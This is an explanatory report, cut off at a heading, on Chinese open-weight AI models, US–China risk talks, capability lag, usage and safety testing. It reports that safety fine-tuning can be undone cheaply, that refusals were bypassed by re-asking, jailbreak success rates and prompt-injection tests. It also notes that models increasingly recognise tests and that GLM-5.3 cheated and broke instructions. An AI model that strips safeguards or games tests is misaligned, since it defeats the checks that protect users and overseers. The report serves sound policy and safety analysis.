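# Chinese Open-Weight AI Models and the Prospects for a US–China Agreement on AI Risk

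## What is an open-weight model, and what could rival states agree about it?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, anyone can download, run and alter. Chinese companies publish some of the most capable open-weight models. The strongest American models are closed, which means the weights stay on the developer's servers and users can reach the models only through those servers. In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on AI risk and a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. Open-weight models complicate such talks because a government that accepts a rule about AI has little power over copies of models its companies have already released.

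### Weights and degrees of openness

A language model turns text into numbers, then combines them with its weights in a fixed series of multiplications and additions to produce a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. The code for this is short and much of it is public, but the weights are expensive to produce. Training starts with random weights and repeatedly adjusts them slightly until the model predicts an enormous body of text well. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive, but running it requires a server with several powerful chips.

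Engineers measure the size of a training run by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it uses. A common rule of thumb estimates this as six times the number of weights used at each step, times the number of word-pieces in the training text. Training a model that uses 100 billion weights per step on 20 trillion word-pieces therefore takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × (2 × 10¹³), or 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The figure leaves out later rounds of training and is only a rough guide to ability, but a regulator can write it into a rule before anyone knows what the finished model can do.

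Most downloadable models are open-weight rather than open source, though newspapers often call them "open source". *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) explains that the developer usually publishes the weights but withholds the training data and training code, and that the licence may restrict use. More than 100 experts worked on the report, with advice from nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations, including China. The table condenses the report's scale of access.

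| Access | What an outsider can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing | Google's Flamingo |
| Access through the developer's servers | Send requests and receive answers | Anthropic's Claude 4 |
| Fine-tuning on the developer's servers | Train the model further for a particular use | OpenAI's GPT-5 |
| Open-weight | Download the weights, run them anywhere, alter them | DeepSeek's R1, Meta's Llama 4 |
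| Weights, data and code | Also study the training, and in principle repeat it | BigScience's BLOOM |

The best-known Chinese developer is DeepSeek, a startup in Hangzhou. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) recounts that DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025 caused the chipmaker Nvidia the largest one-day loss that any company had suffered on the US stock market. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, makes the Qwen models, which developers use around the world. Baidu, a search company, long kept its models closed but later began to publish the weights of some of its flagships. Z.AI grew out of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM series. Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, makes Kimi.

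### What happens to the safeguards

When someone asks a closed model for help breaking into a hospital's computer network, the request reaches the provider's server from an account, often one with a payment card attached. A filter, which is a separate program, reads the request and may block it. If the request gets through, the developer has also trained the model to decline requests like this. A second filter can check the answer before the user receives it. The provider also keeps records, so it may notice someone who splits an attack into fifty innocent-looking questions, and it can close the account. When somebody finds a phrasing that gets past the filter, the provider changes the filter for every user at once.

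If the same person instead downloads an open model and runs it on a private machine, the provider's filters don't come with it, because they are separate programs that run on the provider's computers. Some developers publish a filter alongside the weights, but the user decides whether to switch it on. The developer has no account to close and sees no record of the request.

The UK AI Security Institute, which tests AI models for the British government, says in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that monitoring, filters and user bans all depend on control over access to the model, which a developer gives up by releasing the weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written for the Chinese developer Z.AI and for Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety and governance in China, makes the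 same point. It accepts that after release a developer can no longer detect patterns of abuse or trace a harmful use to its source, and that users can remove any marks that label text or images as machine-made.

Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company, which can run its own filters and keep its own records. The China technology specialist Samm Sacks argues, as Semafor reported, that safety depends on who owns and operates the server, not on who made the model. That should reassure an American firm that fears its data will end up in China, since the firm can run a Chinese model on its own machines. But attackers can also use their own servers, so the argument doesn't address misuse.

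Once a model has been downloaded, the main safeguard left is its training to refuse harmful requests, and that training is shallow. Developers teach the model to refuse by fine-tuning it, which means giving it a short extra round of training on examples, in this case harmful requests paired with refusals. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an explanation from Jain and colleagues (2023) that fine-tuning rarely changes what a model can do and usually adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath. Anyone who holds the weights can make those abilities usable again by fine-tuning the model on harmful requests paired with helpful answers.

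Removing a model's safety training takes little effort. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists several experiments, including one in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of a 70-billion-weight Llama 2 model for under $200 of computing, and another in which Yang and colleagues did much the same with about 100 examples. Those were early models. Researchers have since designed training methods to resist this kind of tampering, but the update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that fewer than 100 examples could reverse those methods too. The attacker doesn't have to write the examples, because the original model will produce them if prompted in the right way, as Tse and colleagues point out. Sometimes fine-tuning is unnecessary. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tasks, the institute got past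 the refusals by asking again a few times.

Closed models share some of this weakness. One team in the same list removed a closed model's protections through the fine-tuning service that its provider sold, though the provider could at least shut down the service or withdraw the altered model. Fine-tuning the largest open models takes costly hardware and expertise, so Tse and colleagues expect well-resourced groups to do most of the tampering with the most capable models. But any such group can publish its altered copy, which people with no special skill can then download.

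Leaving dangerous material out of the training text is a more durable protection, because fine-tuning cannot restore knowledge the model never had. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* reports that such filtering resisted harmful fine-tuning more than ten times better than defences added after training. But filtering does not stop a user from supplying the missing information in a document.

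### Why a release is final

Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete a model's page, and Bengio and colleagues think this deters many casual wrongdoers. But deletion doesn't remove copies that people have already downloaded, and anyone who has one can post it elsewhere. Because those copies can stay in use, the maker of an open-weight model can only fix a flaw by publishing a corrected version and hoping that people switch to it, whereas the maker of a closed model can fix it for everyone at once.

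A developer can release a closed model's weights later but can never withdraw them once they are public, so checks must come before publication to be effective. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI first had vetted security partners try GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then offered wider access through its servers, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

Weights can also spread through theft. Thieves who copied a closed model's weights could strip its safeguards by the same methods, and they would have a more capable model to work with. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of this kind as of December 2025.

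Distillation is a slower way to copy a closed model, but it doesn't require the model's weights. A developer sends a strong model many questions, collects the answers, and trains a weaker model on the pairs. The weaker model gains part of the stronger one's ability for a fraction of the original cost. American critics accuse Chinese companies of doing this to American models, and Semafor reported that Washington was threatening sanctions over Chinese AI and Beijing was promising to retaliate. Distillation therefore comes up in the same conversations as open weights, although a company can distil models or publish weights without doing the other.

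### The dangers at issue

Open weights most directly affect the risk of misuse by criminals, terrorists and other non-state groups. A capable model can find flaws in software and carry out a multi-step break-in. In biology, the fear is that a model could coach a novice through making a weapon. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule this out in testing. Where those safeguards are filters on a company's servers, an equally capable open model would not have them. Publishing weights also helps defenders and researchers, and these benefits have to be weighed against the risk of misuse.

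Loss of human control is a different danger, in which AI systems act against the intentions of the people responsible for them and those people cannot stop them. Tse and colleagues leave it out of their framework because, they say, no substantial evidence shows that open release makes it worse than closed release does. That seems roughly right, since the danger would probably appear first in the most capable systems, which are closed and mostly American. But if an open model could evade monitoring, it would pass that flaw to everyone who built on it, and no one could withdraw the model.

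AI could also cause a military accident or escalation. A system might misread a radar signal, or recommend a strike faster than officers can question it, and the other side might respond before anyone had established what happened. This can happen with military models that no outsider has seen, so a treaty about publishing weights would do almost nothing to prevent it.

### Who speaks for each side

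The Treasury has handled much of the American side of the talks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng to discuss trade and AI a few days before the September summit (CNA, *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'*, 2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the US Department of Commerce, is responsible for the technical work of testing models, including Chinese ones.

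In China, the Cyberspace Administration regulates the internet and reviews AI services before companies offer them to the public, while the Ministry of Commerce handles export controls. In October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft list that would add 23 AI technologies to those whose export China forbids or restricts, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The draft covers the overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology but exempts access through a developer's servers, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) noted, so Chinese officials, too, now distinguish between using a model and possessing it.

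The two governments use different names for the technology. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements from September. The White House text refers to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and the Chinese text refers to an "AI Dialogue". Super Intelligence is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and in these documents it does not indicate how capable the systems are.

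### Testing, inspection and slowdown

Testing means measuring a model's dangerous abilities and behaviour, before or after release. The UK AI Security Institute gave Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and then tested them in a simulated company network where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. An agreement could oblige developers to run tests like these before release and share the results. Reuters (2026) reported in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* that Bessent expected something more modest from the dialogue, an exchange of "best practices" for testing models before release. Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a clean result is weaker evidence than it used to be.

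Inspection means letting outsiders examine laboratories, data centers, chips or records. American inspectors might walk through a data center in Guizhou, count the chips and compare the serial numbers with purchase records, while Chinese inspectors do the same in Texas. Each side would learn a good deal about the other's strength, which is a large part of why governments resist inspection.

A slowdown is any agreed limit on how fast, how far or at what scale companies develop AI. For instance, both governments could ban training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP for a year. A release threshold is a narrower rule that requires a company to get approval before it publishes the weights of a model above a certain size or level of ability. The company may still build the model, use it and sell access to it. Such a rule could badly hurt a Chinese company whose business depends on publishing weights, but it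 would barely affect an American company that never publishes them.

### From a promise to an inspection

Each of these obligations raises the question of verification, or how one party can find out whether the other is keeping its promise. The weakest arrangement is a declaration alone. Bessent said in November 2026 that Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government can look inside the other's command systems to check this. In a somewhat stronger arrangement, the parties exchange test results or records, which each can examine for inconsistencies. Observation from outside, for example by satellite photographs of data centers, is stronger still, and on-site inspection is the strongest.

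Rivals that will not admit inspectors can still make a verification-light agreement, which works because compliance is visible from outside or because each party has its own reasons to comply. Open weights make compliance easier for outsiders to check. The British institute did not need Beijing's permission to test GLM-5.2, and if China promised not to release the weights of models above a certain level of ability, anyone could watch the download sites and test whatever appeared there. A Chinese institute would need the owner's permission to examine a closed American model as thoroughly, which would include fine-tuning it and looking for the worst it could do.

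## How capable are Chinese open models, and why are they published?

In early December 2026, the best Chinese open-weight model scored about as well on general tests as the best public American models had three months earlier. The lag was about six months or more in hacking and on tests with unpublished questions. Chinese companies got this close with far fewer chips than their American rivals. Several of them have wavered over whether to keep publishing their best models.

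### From DeepSeek R1 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Open-weight models used to perform far worse than closed ones. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, combined the results of four tests into a single score. Meta's Llama 2, a leading open-weight model of 2023, scored 39.9, compared with 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. By December 2024, DeepSeek's V3 had nearly caught up with OpenAI's GPT-4o, scoring 94.1 compared with 95.5.

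DeepSeek built R1 on V3 and published it a month after V3. R1 writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and its "mixture-of-experts" design uses only the most relevant part of the model for each word. DeepSeek invented neither idea. But R1 helped popularise both, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Both ideas are now standard in frontier models.

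Other Chinese companies followed DeepSeek's example. Even Baidu, whose chief executive had publicly bet against open models, released its Ernie 4.5 series, according to Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem*. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has published some specialised models and datasets, but Taipei Times (2026) describes it as having always kept its models closed, and its Doubao app still passed 100 million daily users in December 2025. Alibaba published many Qwen models but, according to Digital Today, kept its first trillion-weight model, released in September 2025, closed.

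In spring 2026, it looked as if Chinese companies might stop publishing their models' weights. Alibaba offered Qwen3.6-Plus only through its own cloud, and Z.AI kept GLM-5-Turbo closed. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* attributes the shift to the teams' need to make money. Z.AI and MiniMax, a Shanghai startup, had recently gone public, and a price war in China had left little profit in selling access to models.

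The retreat was short. DeepSeek published V4-Pro in April, and Z.AI followed in June with GLM-5.2, which won praise in Silicon Valley for matching Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at agentic work, or long tasks done with software tools (Axios, *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*). Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out in July, with 2.8 trillion weights according to Shen (2026, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). Alibaba then reversed course and published the weights of its 2.4-trillion-weight Qwen3.8 flagship on 13 August, the same day that DeepSeek launched the official version of V4-Pro (Lv, 2026, *China's AI Giants Embrace Open Weights*).

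Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3, which has 3 trillion weights according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). Moonshot began selling access to K3.1 Pro on 23 October and published its weights on 4 November. At launch, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points on its main index, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 53. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) states that no previous model with published or promised weights had come so close to the top.

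### How far behind the frontier?

The usual measure of capability lag is the time since a public closed model first scored as high as the best open-weight model on some set of tests. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculates it with an index that Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models over several years. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before the Kimi weights came out. No better open model appeared in the following month, so by 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days. The lag grows by one day every day and drops whenever someone publishes a stronger open model, so the date of an estimate matters a good deal.

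Others have applied a similar idea to different tests. Epoch AI, a research group, combines dozens of tests into a Capabilities Index and keeps a separate version for cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute matches open models with closed ones on its own hacking tasks. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, uses 17 tests, eight of which have private questions.

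| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Hacking (GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro) | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking (GLM-5.3) | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Nine tests with public questions | 4–6 months |
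| *How far behind are open models?* | Eight tests with private questions | 8–10 months |

The spread arises partly because the tests measure different skills. Chinese developers have put great effort into coding and mathematics, and their models are weaker elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the group's findings, reports that open-weight models trailed by about seven months at interpreting photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

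The difference between results on public and private questions is more of a problem. Published questions can end up in a model's training text, and developers can also train models on similar ones. If open-weight developers do this more, or if their models' abilities carry over less well to unfamiliar problems, public tests will overstate their models' ability. A trial by Epoch AI is consistent with this, though it used only 11 tasks. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that staff gave six models tasks from their own jobs, and the open-weight models struggled even with well-defined ones.

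The measured lag also depends on which closed models are included in the comparison. The British institute had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, so its July 2026 figure suggested that Chinese developers were catching up. But the closed models that GLM-5.2 matched came out in November 2025 and February 2026. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability the institute had seen, and the institute warned that its result could not predict whether open models would make similar jumps. By October, open models had still not quite matched them. GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, just under GPT-5.5 at 162 and Mythos Preview at 165, while the best closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart caution that some of these scores rest on only a few tests. The comparison also predates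 the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, so timing may explain part of the gap between Epoch AI's figure and Raschka's.

Chinese open models tend to lag further behind on long tasks than on short ones. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on the UK AI Security Institute's short hacking tasks and almost seven months behind in its simulated company network. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse in that network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been the best model at hacking when it was released. The institute treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls halfway lacks hacking skill or just fails to keep track of a long plan.

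Even the general scores are imprecise. Epoch AI scored Kimi K2.6, Moonshot's April 2026 model, at 151.6 on its main index, with an uncertainty range of 148 to 159. That range is wider than the eight-point gap Epoch reports between open and closed models, although errors may raise or lower both groups' scores together and so partly cancel out in the comparison.

All of these figures compare public models. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, and this applies to both countries. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's head of security, told Axios in June that China might well have very good models it had not shown anyone. So the lag between public releases may differ from the American lead over China, which is what politicians and executives usually mean when they give a number. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that China was six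 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber abilities. In June David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, gave a figure of six to nine months.

For misuse, what matters most is when anyone can download a model with a given ability, and the hacking figures are the best guide to that. They suggest that in about six months, give or take a couple of months, a downloadable model will be able to carry out an attack that only a closed model can manage today. Most of the models that set this pace are Chinese. Raschka puts the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind the frontier, almost twice as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

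### Who uses them

The most quoted adoption figures come from OpenRouter, a marketplace through which programmers send requests to hundreds of models. In the week to 22 November 2026, it handled 210 trillion tokens, the word-pieces that models read and write. According to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*, six of the nine busiest models were Chinese and processed 111 trillion tokens, while the three American ones processed 19 trillion. Even if American models had processed all of the remaining 80 trillion or so, the six Chinese models would still have processed more. A year earlier, the whole platform handled about 7 trillion tokens a week, and only one Chinese model, MiniMax M2, was in the top nine.

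The lead depends heavily on one small, cheap model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash-1017, which accounted for 31% of all the traffic. OpenRouter's count also misses most of the market, including the developers' own services, the big cloud companies, consumer apps, and copies that firms run on their own machines. The first three probably account for a lot of use of American models, and the last for a lot of use of Chinese ones. OpenRouter's customers also shop around for models, so they may be more sensitive to price than most users.

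The ranking of models by spending differs from the ranking by tokens. Chen (2026), in *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus*, reports for a Chinese state-run site that writing software from a specification is the largest category of spending on the platform. Claude Opus 5.5 took 22% of spending in that category, and Kimi K3.1 Pro came second with 10.1%. Many companies seem to use a cheap model for routine work and pay for an expensive one when the job is hard. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, compared using a frontier model for everyday work to "driving a Ferrari to Whole Foods" (Axios, *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*).

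Downloads favour China even more. Alibaba's Qwen models passed 3 billion downloads in six months, against 418 million for Google's open models and 227 million for Meta's, according to Hugging Face figures quoted in the state-run Global Times (Zhang Weilan, 2026, *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot*). But download counts don't show how many people use a model, because software can fetch the same model again each time a server starts. A small model that runs on a laptop will also collect far more downloads than a giant one that needs a rack of chips. A better sign of influence is how many people build on a model. Luong counted over 100,000 altered versions of Qwen on Hugging Face in March 2026, and by August the Qwen team counted more than 300,000.

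### Why companies publish the weights

Chinese companies publish their models' weights partly because they are short of chips. A company with a popular closed model needs enough chips to serve every customer, whereas published weights let customers and hosting firms use their own. Chinese companies have much less to spend on chips than American ones. Luong cites estimates by Bloomberg Intelligence, a research service, that four American technology companies invested at least $350 billion in AI in 2025 and that China's main cloud providers invested less than $40 billion, though Bank of America put China's figure at $98 billion. American export controls further limit Chinese companies' access to chips.

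Chinese laboratories have also learned to train capable models with less compute. By Epoch AI's estimates, Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly an eleventh of what OpenAI used for GPT-5, and the two models scored within two points of each other. The GPT-5 figure is partly guesswork, and Kimi K2.5 came out almost six months later, which gave Moonshot more time to learn from others' methods. Publishing also helps, since each laboratory can build on what the others release.

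Publishing weights attracts users who would not trust a Chinese supplier with their data, and it helps with hiring. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that engineers take pride in seeing others follow their work and that giving work away makes a company attractive to join. It's hard to check how much this matters, since most of the evidence is what founders say about themselves.

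Alibaba has a more ordinary commercial reason to publish its models, because it sells computing. A developer who starts with a free Qwen model may later rent Alibaba's servers to run it, or pay for a stronger closed model. But rival hosts can offer the same weights, so the free model has to bring Alibaba more business than it gives away to them. A series that attracts few developers also brings in few cloud customers. Digital Today reported that Alibaba cited low download figures when it closed its Omni series, which handles sound and images as well as text.

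Moonshot and Alibaba have since compromised by selling access to a model before publishing its weights. Moonshot waited 12 days to release the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Alibaba waited ten days with Qwen3.8. Prices have also risen. Luong estimates that Kimi K2.5 cost about $1.20 per million tokens in January 2026, assuming three input tokens for every output token. That was a quarter of the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which had the same score. At the October prices Willison quotes, the same mix costs $4 per million tokens for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the same as for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Developers can still find much cheaper models below the top tier. In the British tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

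Luong's own explanation concerns factories. The "two loops" of the title are a digital one, in which wide use of open models leads to improvements that attract more users, and a physical one, in which cheap models spread through Chinese factories, warehouses and robots, and the data from this work is used to improve industrial AI. Export controls on chips do little to slow the physical loop. This explanation is plausible, but a factory that runs a downloaded model privately keeps its data, so DeepSeek or Alibaba gets none of it unless someone arranges to share it. Beijing has tried to encourage such arrangements by letting companies record data as an asset on their balance sheets. Luong says only that the advantage "may compound", and that caution seems right because nobody has measured the effect yet.

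The state encourages companies to publish open models but, as far as the public record shows, doesn't order them to. The government's "AI+" plan of August 2025 set targets for using AI across industry, science and public services, and free models suit that aim. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut data centres' power bills by up to half, and Beijing also subsidises customers who pay for access to models. But this money supports AI in general, and ByteDance has prospered while keeping its models closed. Luong leaves open whether China chose openness as a strategy or fell back on it out of necessity. The companies' behaviour in 2026 suggests that they hesitate to publish unless it benefits their business. If so, a limit on publishing would hurt some of them much more than others, and Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* is probably right that the future of open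 models depends more on economics than on ability.

### The distillation dispute

American companies say the lag is short because Chinese developers distilled American models. OpenAI told the *Financial Times* in January 2025 that it had seen signs of this from DeepSeek. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which Anthropic does not offer in China. It said it had traced the activity through IP addresses and other technical records.

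DeepSeek had already answered the earlier charge in the version of the R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025. The paper said that DeepSeek had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, but that the web pages in its training text included many answers written by OpenAI's models. This is hard for outsiders to disprove, because a model that sounds like ChatGPT, or even calls itself ChatGPT, may have picked up the habit from the web. Server logs are much better evidence, but the accuser holds them, and they show what someone asked but not what a laboratory did with the answers.

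Distillation is a normal technique, and DeepSeek openly used R1 to train smaller models based on Qwen and Llama. The American complaint is about fake accounts and broken terms of service. It is somewhat inconsistent with American companies' own practice of training on writing without the authors' consent.

Distillation probably explains some of the Chinese laboratories' progress, but not most of it. In its accusation, Anthropic attributed about 13 million exchanges to MiniMax and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. A small set of well-chosen answers can teach a model a particular skill, but 150,000 exchanges can't account for most of the knowledge in DeepSeek's models. Copying answers also doesn't explain the advances in design that Luong credits to Chinese laboratories. American companies could therefore probably lengthen the lag somewhat by policing their accounts better.

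Washington and Beijing exchanged threats over sanctions in July 2026. The Chinese state press presents such American restrictions as politically motivated. The two governments still announced their AI dialogue in September, and in November Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on the date it had promised.

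## How do Chinese open models perform in safety tests?

Chinese open-weight models agree to dangerous requests more often than the best American closed models, and testers usually find their safeguards easier to get around. The Chinese models are also less capable at the most dangerous tasks. Refusal rates differ partly because testers often compare a Chinese model running without filters to an American one that still has its provider's filters. Fewer published tests compare Chinese open-weight models with open-weight models from elsewhere, and in the clearest of these the gap is smaller.

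### What makes a model dangerous

Journalists may call a Chinese model unsafe because it is good at hacking, because anyone can download it, or because its developer did little safety work. Each claim needs its own test. To measure ability, testers switch off whatever safeguards they can, because even a skilled model scores zero on a task it refuses. To measure the effect of openness, they can run the same model with and without its provider's filters. The fairest way to judge a developer's safety work is to compare its model with others, all without provider filters, and to ask what the developer tested before release.

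A much-quoted test by SaferAI, a nonprofit, examined capability and refusal together, comparing GLM-5.2 with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind on hacking and biology, but it refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use-biology tasks. Claude refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it, so the comparison of the two models' hacking ability is incomplete.

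Accepting a "dual-use" task is not always a failure, because such work can serve medicine or defence as well as attack. A security firm hired by a hospital to break into its network needs much the same help as a criminal. But if a model accepts every such task, someone else has to do all the screening for misuse.

### How much harm the models could do

*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's testers at CAISI, found the Chinese model much weaker at hacking than the American models tested. The testers downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran it on their own servers. For the ability tests, they switched off the American providers' filters, though every model kept the refusals trained into it. One benchmark, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript and scores how far a model gets towards a working attack on each. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, compared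 with 38% for Claude Opus 4.8, 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Claude Mythos Preview.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI ran the same kind of test on Moonshot's Kimi K3 and published the results on 23 July, four days before the model's weights were due to be released. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. K3 never achieved the most serious result, running an attacker's own code on the target. The strongest models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

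UK AISI and CAISI also tested K3 on UK AISI's simulated company network, where a full attack takes 32 steps. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models had done so in six and seven. The network has no defenders and includes a deliberate way in, so UK AISI and CAISI conclude only that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks once given initial access. Their estimate of K3's overall hacking ability is rough because it is based on ExploitBench alone.

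Developers' own scores can make a model look stronger than outside tests do. DeepSeek's results put V4-Pro about two months behind the best American models in April 2026. CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind, using benchmarks chosen in advance that included some unpublished tasks. CAISI scores models on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a given task by ten. V4-Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times as high.

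That evaluation covered ability and cost but reported no tests of safeguards. It therefore provides little evidence of whether DeepSeek had made the model safe, though a less capable model may well do less harm.

GLM-5.3 is the Chinese model whose hacking ability has caused the most alarm. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), found that it could build complete attacks on its own, as Mythos Preview could. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview so that defenders could use it first. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security-testing firm Irregular also saw GLM-5.3 succeed at multi-stage attacks. In separate tests the model broke its instructions, which is a problem for legitimate users as well as for victims of attacks.

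### What the models refuse

SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused nothing, while CAISI found that it refused most malicious requests. Much of the difference comes from the tasks. CAISI wrote 30 hacking requests, each with an openly malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public "jailbreaks" (phrasings meant to get past a model's safeguards). The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks CAISI gave it, which request an attack without stating a criminal motive. It seems to react more to malicious wording than to the work requested, and criminals can easily omit their motive.

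Kimi K3 also attempted the attacks that UK AISI and CAISI assigned it. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models that CAISI tested, but more often and in more detail than the American ones. CAISI did not score whether the answers were correct, so the results show how willing the models were to answer, but not how much their answers would help an attacker.

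Earlier DeepSeek models had much weaker safeguards. In September 2025, NIST (2025), the standards agency that houses CAISI, reported that R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model tested, answered 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* reports that the evaluation covered three DeepSeek and four American models on 19 benchmarks. GLM-5.2 did better in 2026, but this does not establish a trend because the model comes from another developer and CAISI used a different test.

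Anthropic found weak safeguards in Z.ai's GLM-5.3 too. In simulated attacks by Fasano and colleagues, simple techniques got past them between 64% and 100% of the time but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and ran the test itself, which is a reason for others to repeat it.

These comparisons also tend to mix the effects of a developer's training with the effects of openness. In its safeguard tests, CAISI left the American providers' filters on and ran the Chinese models without any, to match what a user would get from the American services and from downloaded Chinese weights. This is a sensible way to test what an attacker can obtain, but a poor way to compare how carefully the companies trained their models, since an American open-weight model on a private server would also lack those filters.

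GLM-5.2 did well in one area of CAISI's report, resisting hostile instructions hidden in emails or documents. An agent, which is a model that uses software to carry out a task, can come across such instructions and obey them. None of 31 public attacks of this kind succeeded against GLM-5.2. CAISI then used a program that repeatedly generated new attacks, and GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more of them than other open-weight models did, though fewer than the closed American models. This resistance matters to a company that wants to let a model read its email, but it has little to do with whether the model would help a criminal.

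Closed American models also have safety failures. The Next Web reports that the research nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of "universal" jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro* (Ma et al., 2026) compared Chinese and American models and found all of them highly vulnerable to deliberate attack.

### With filters and without

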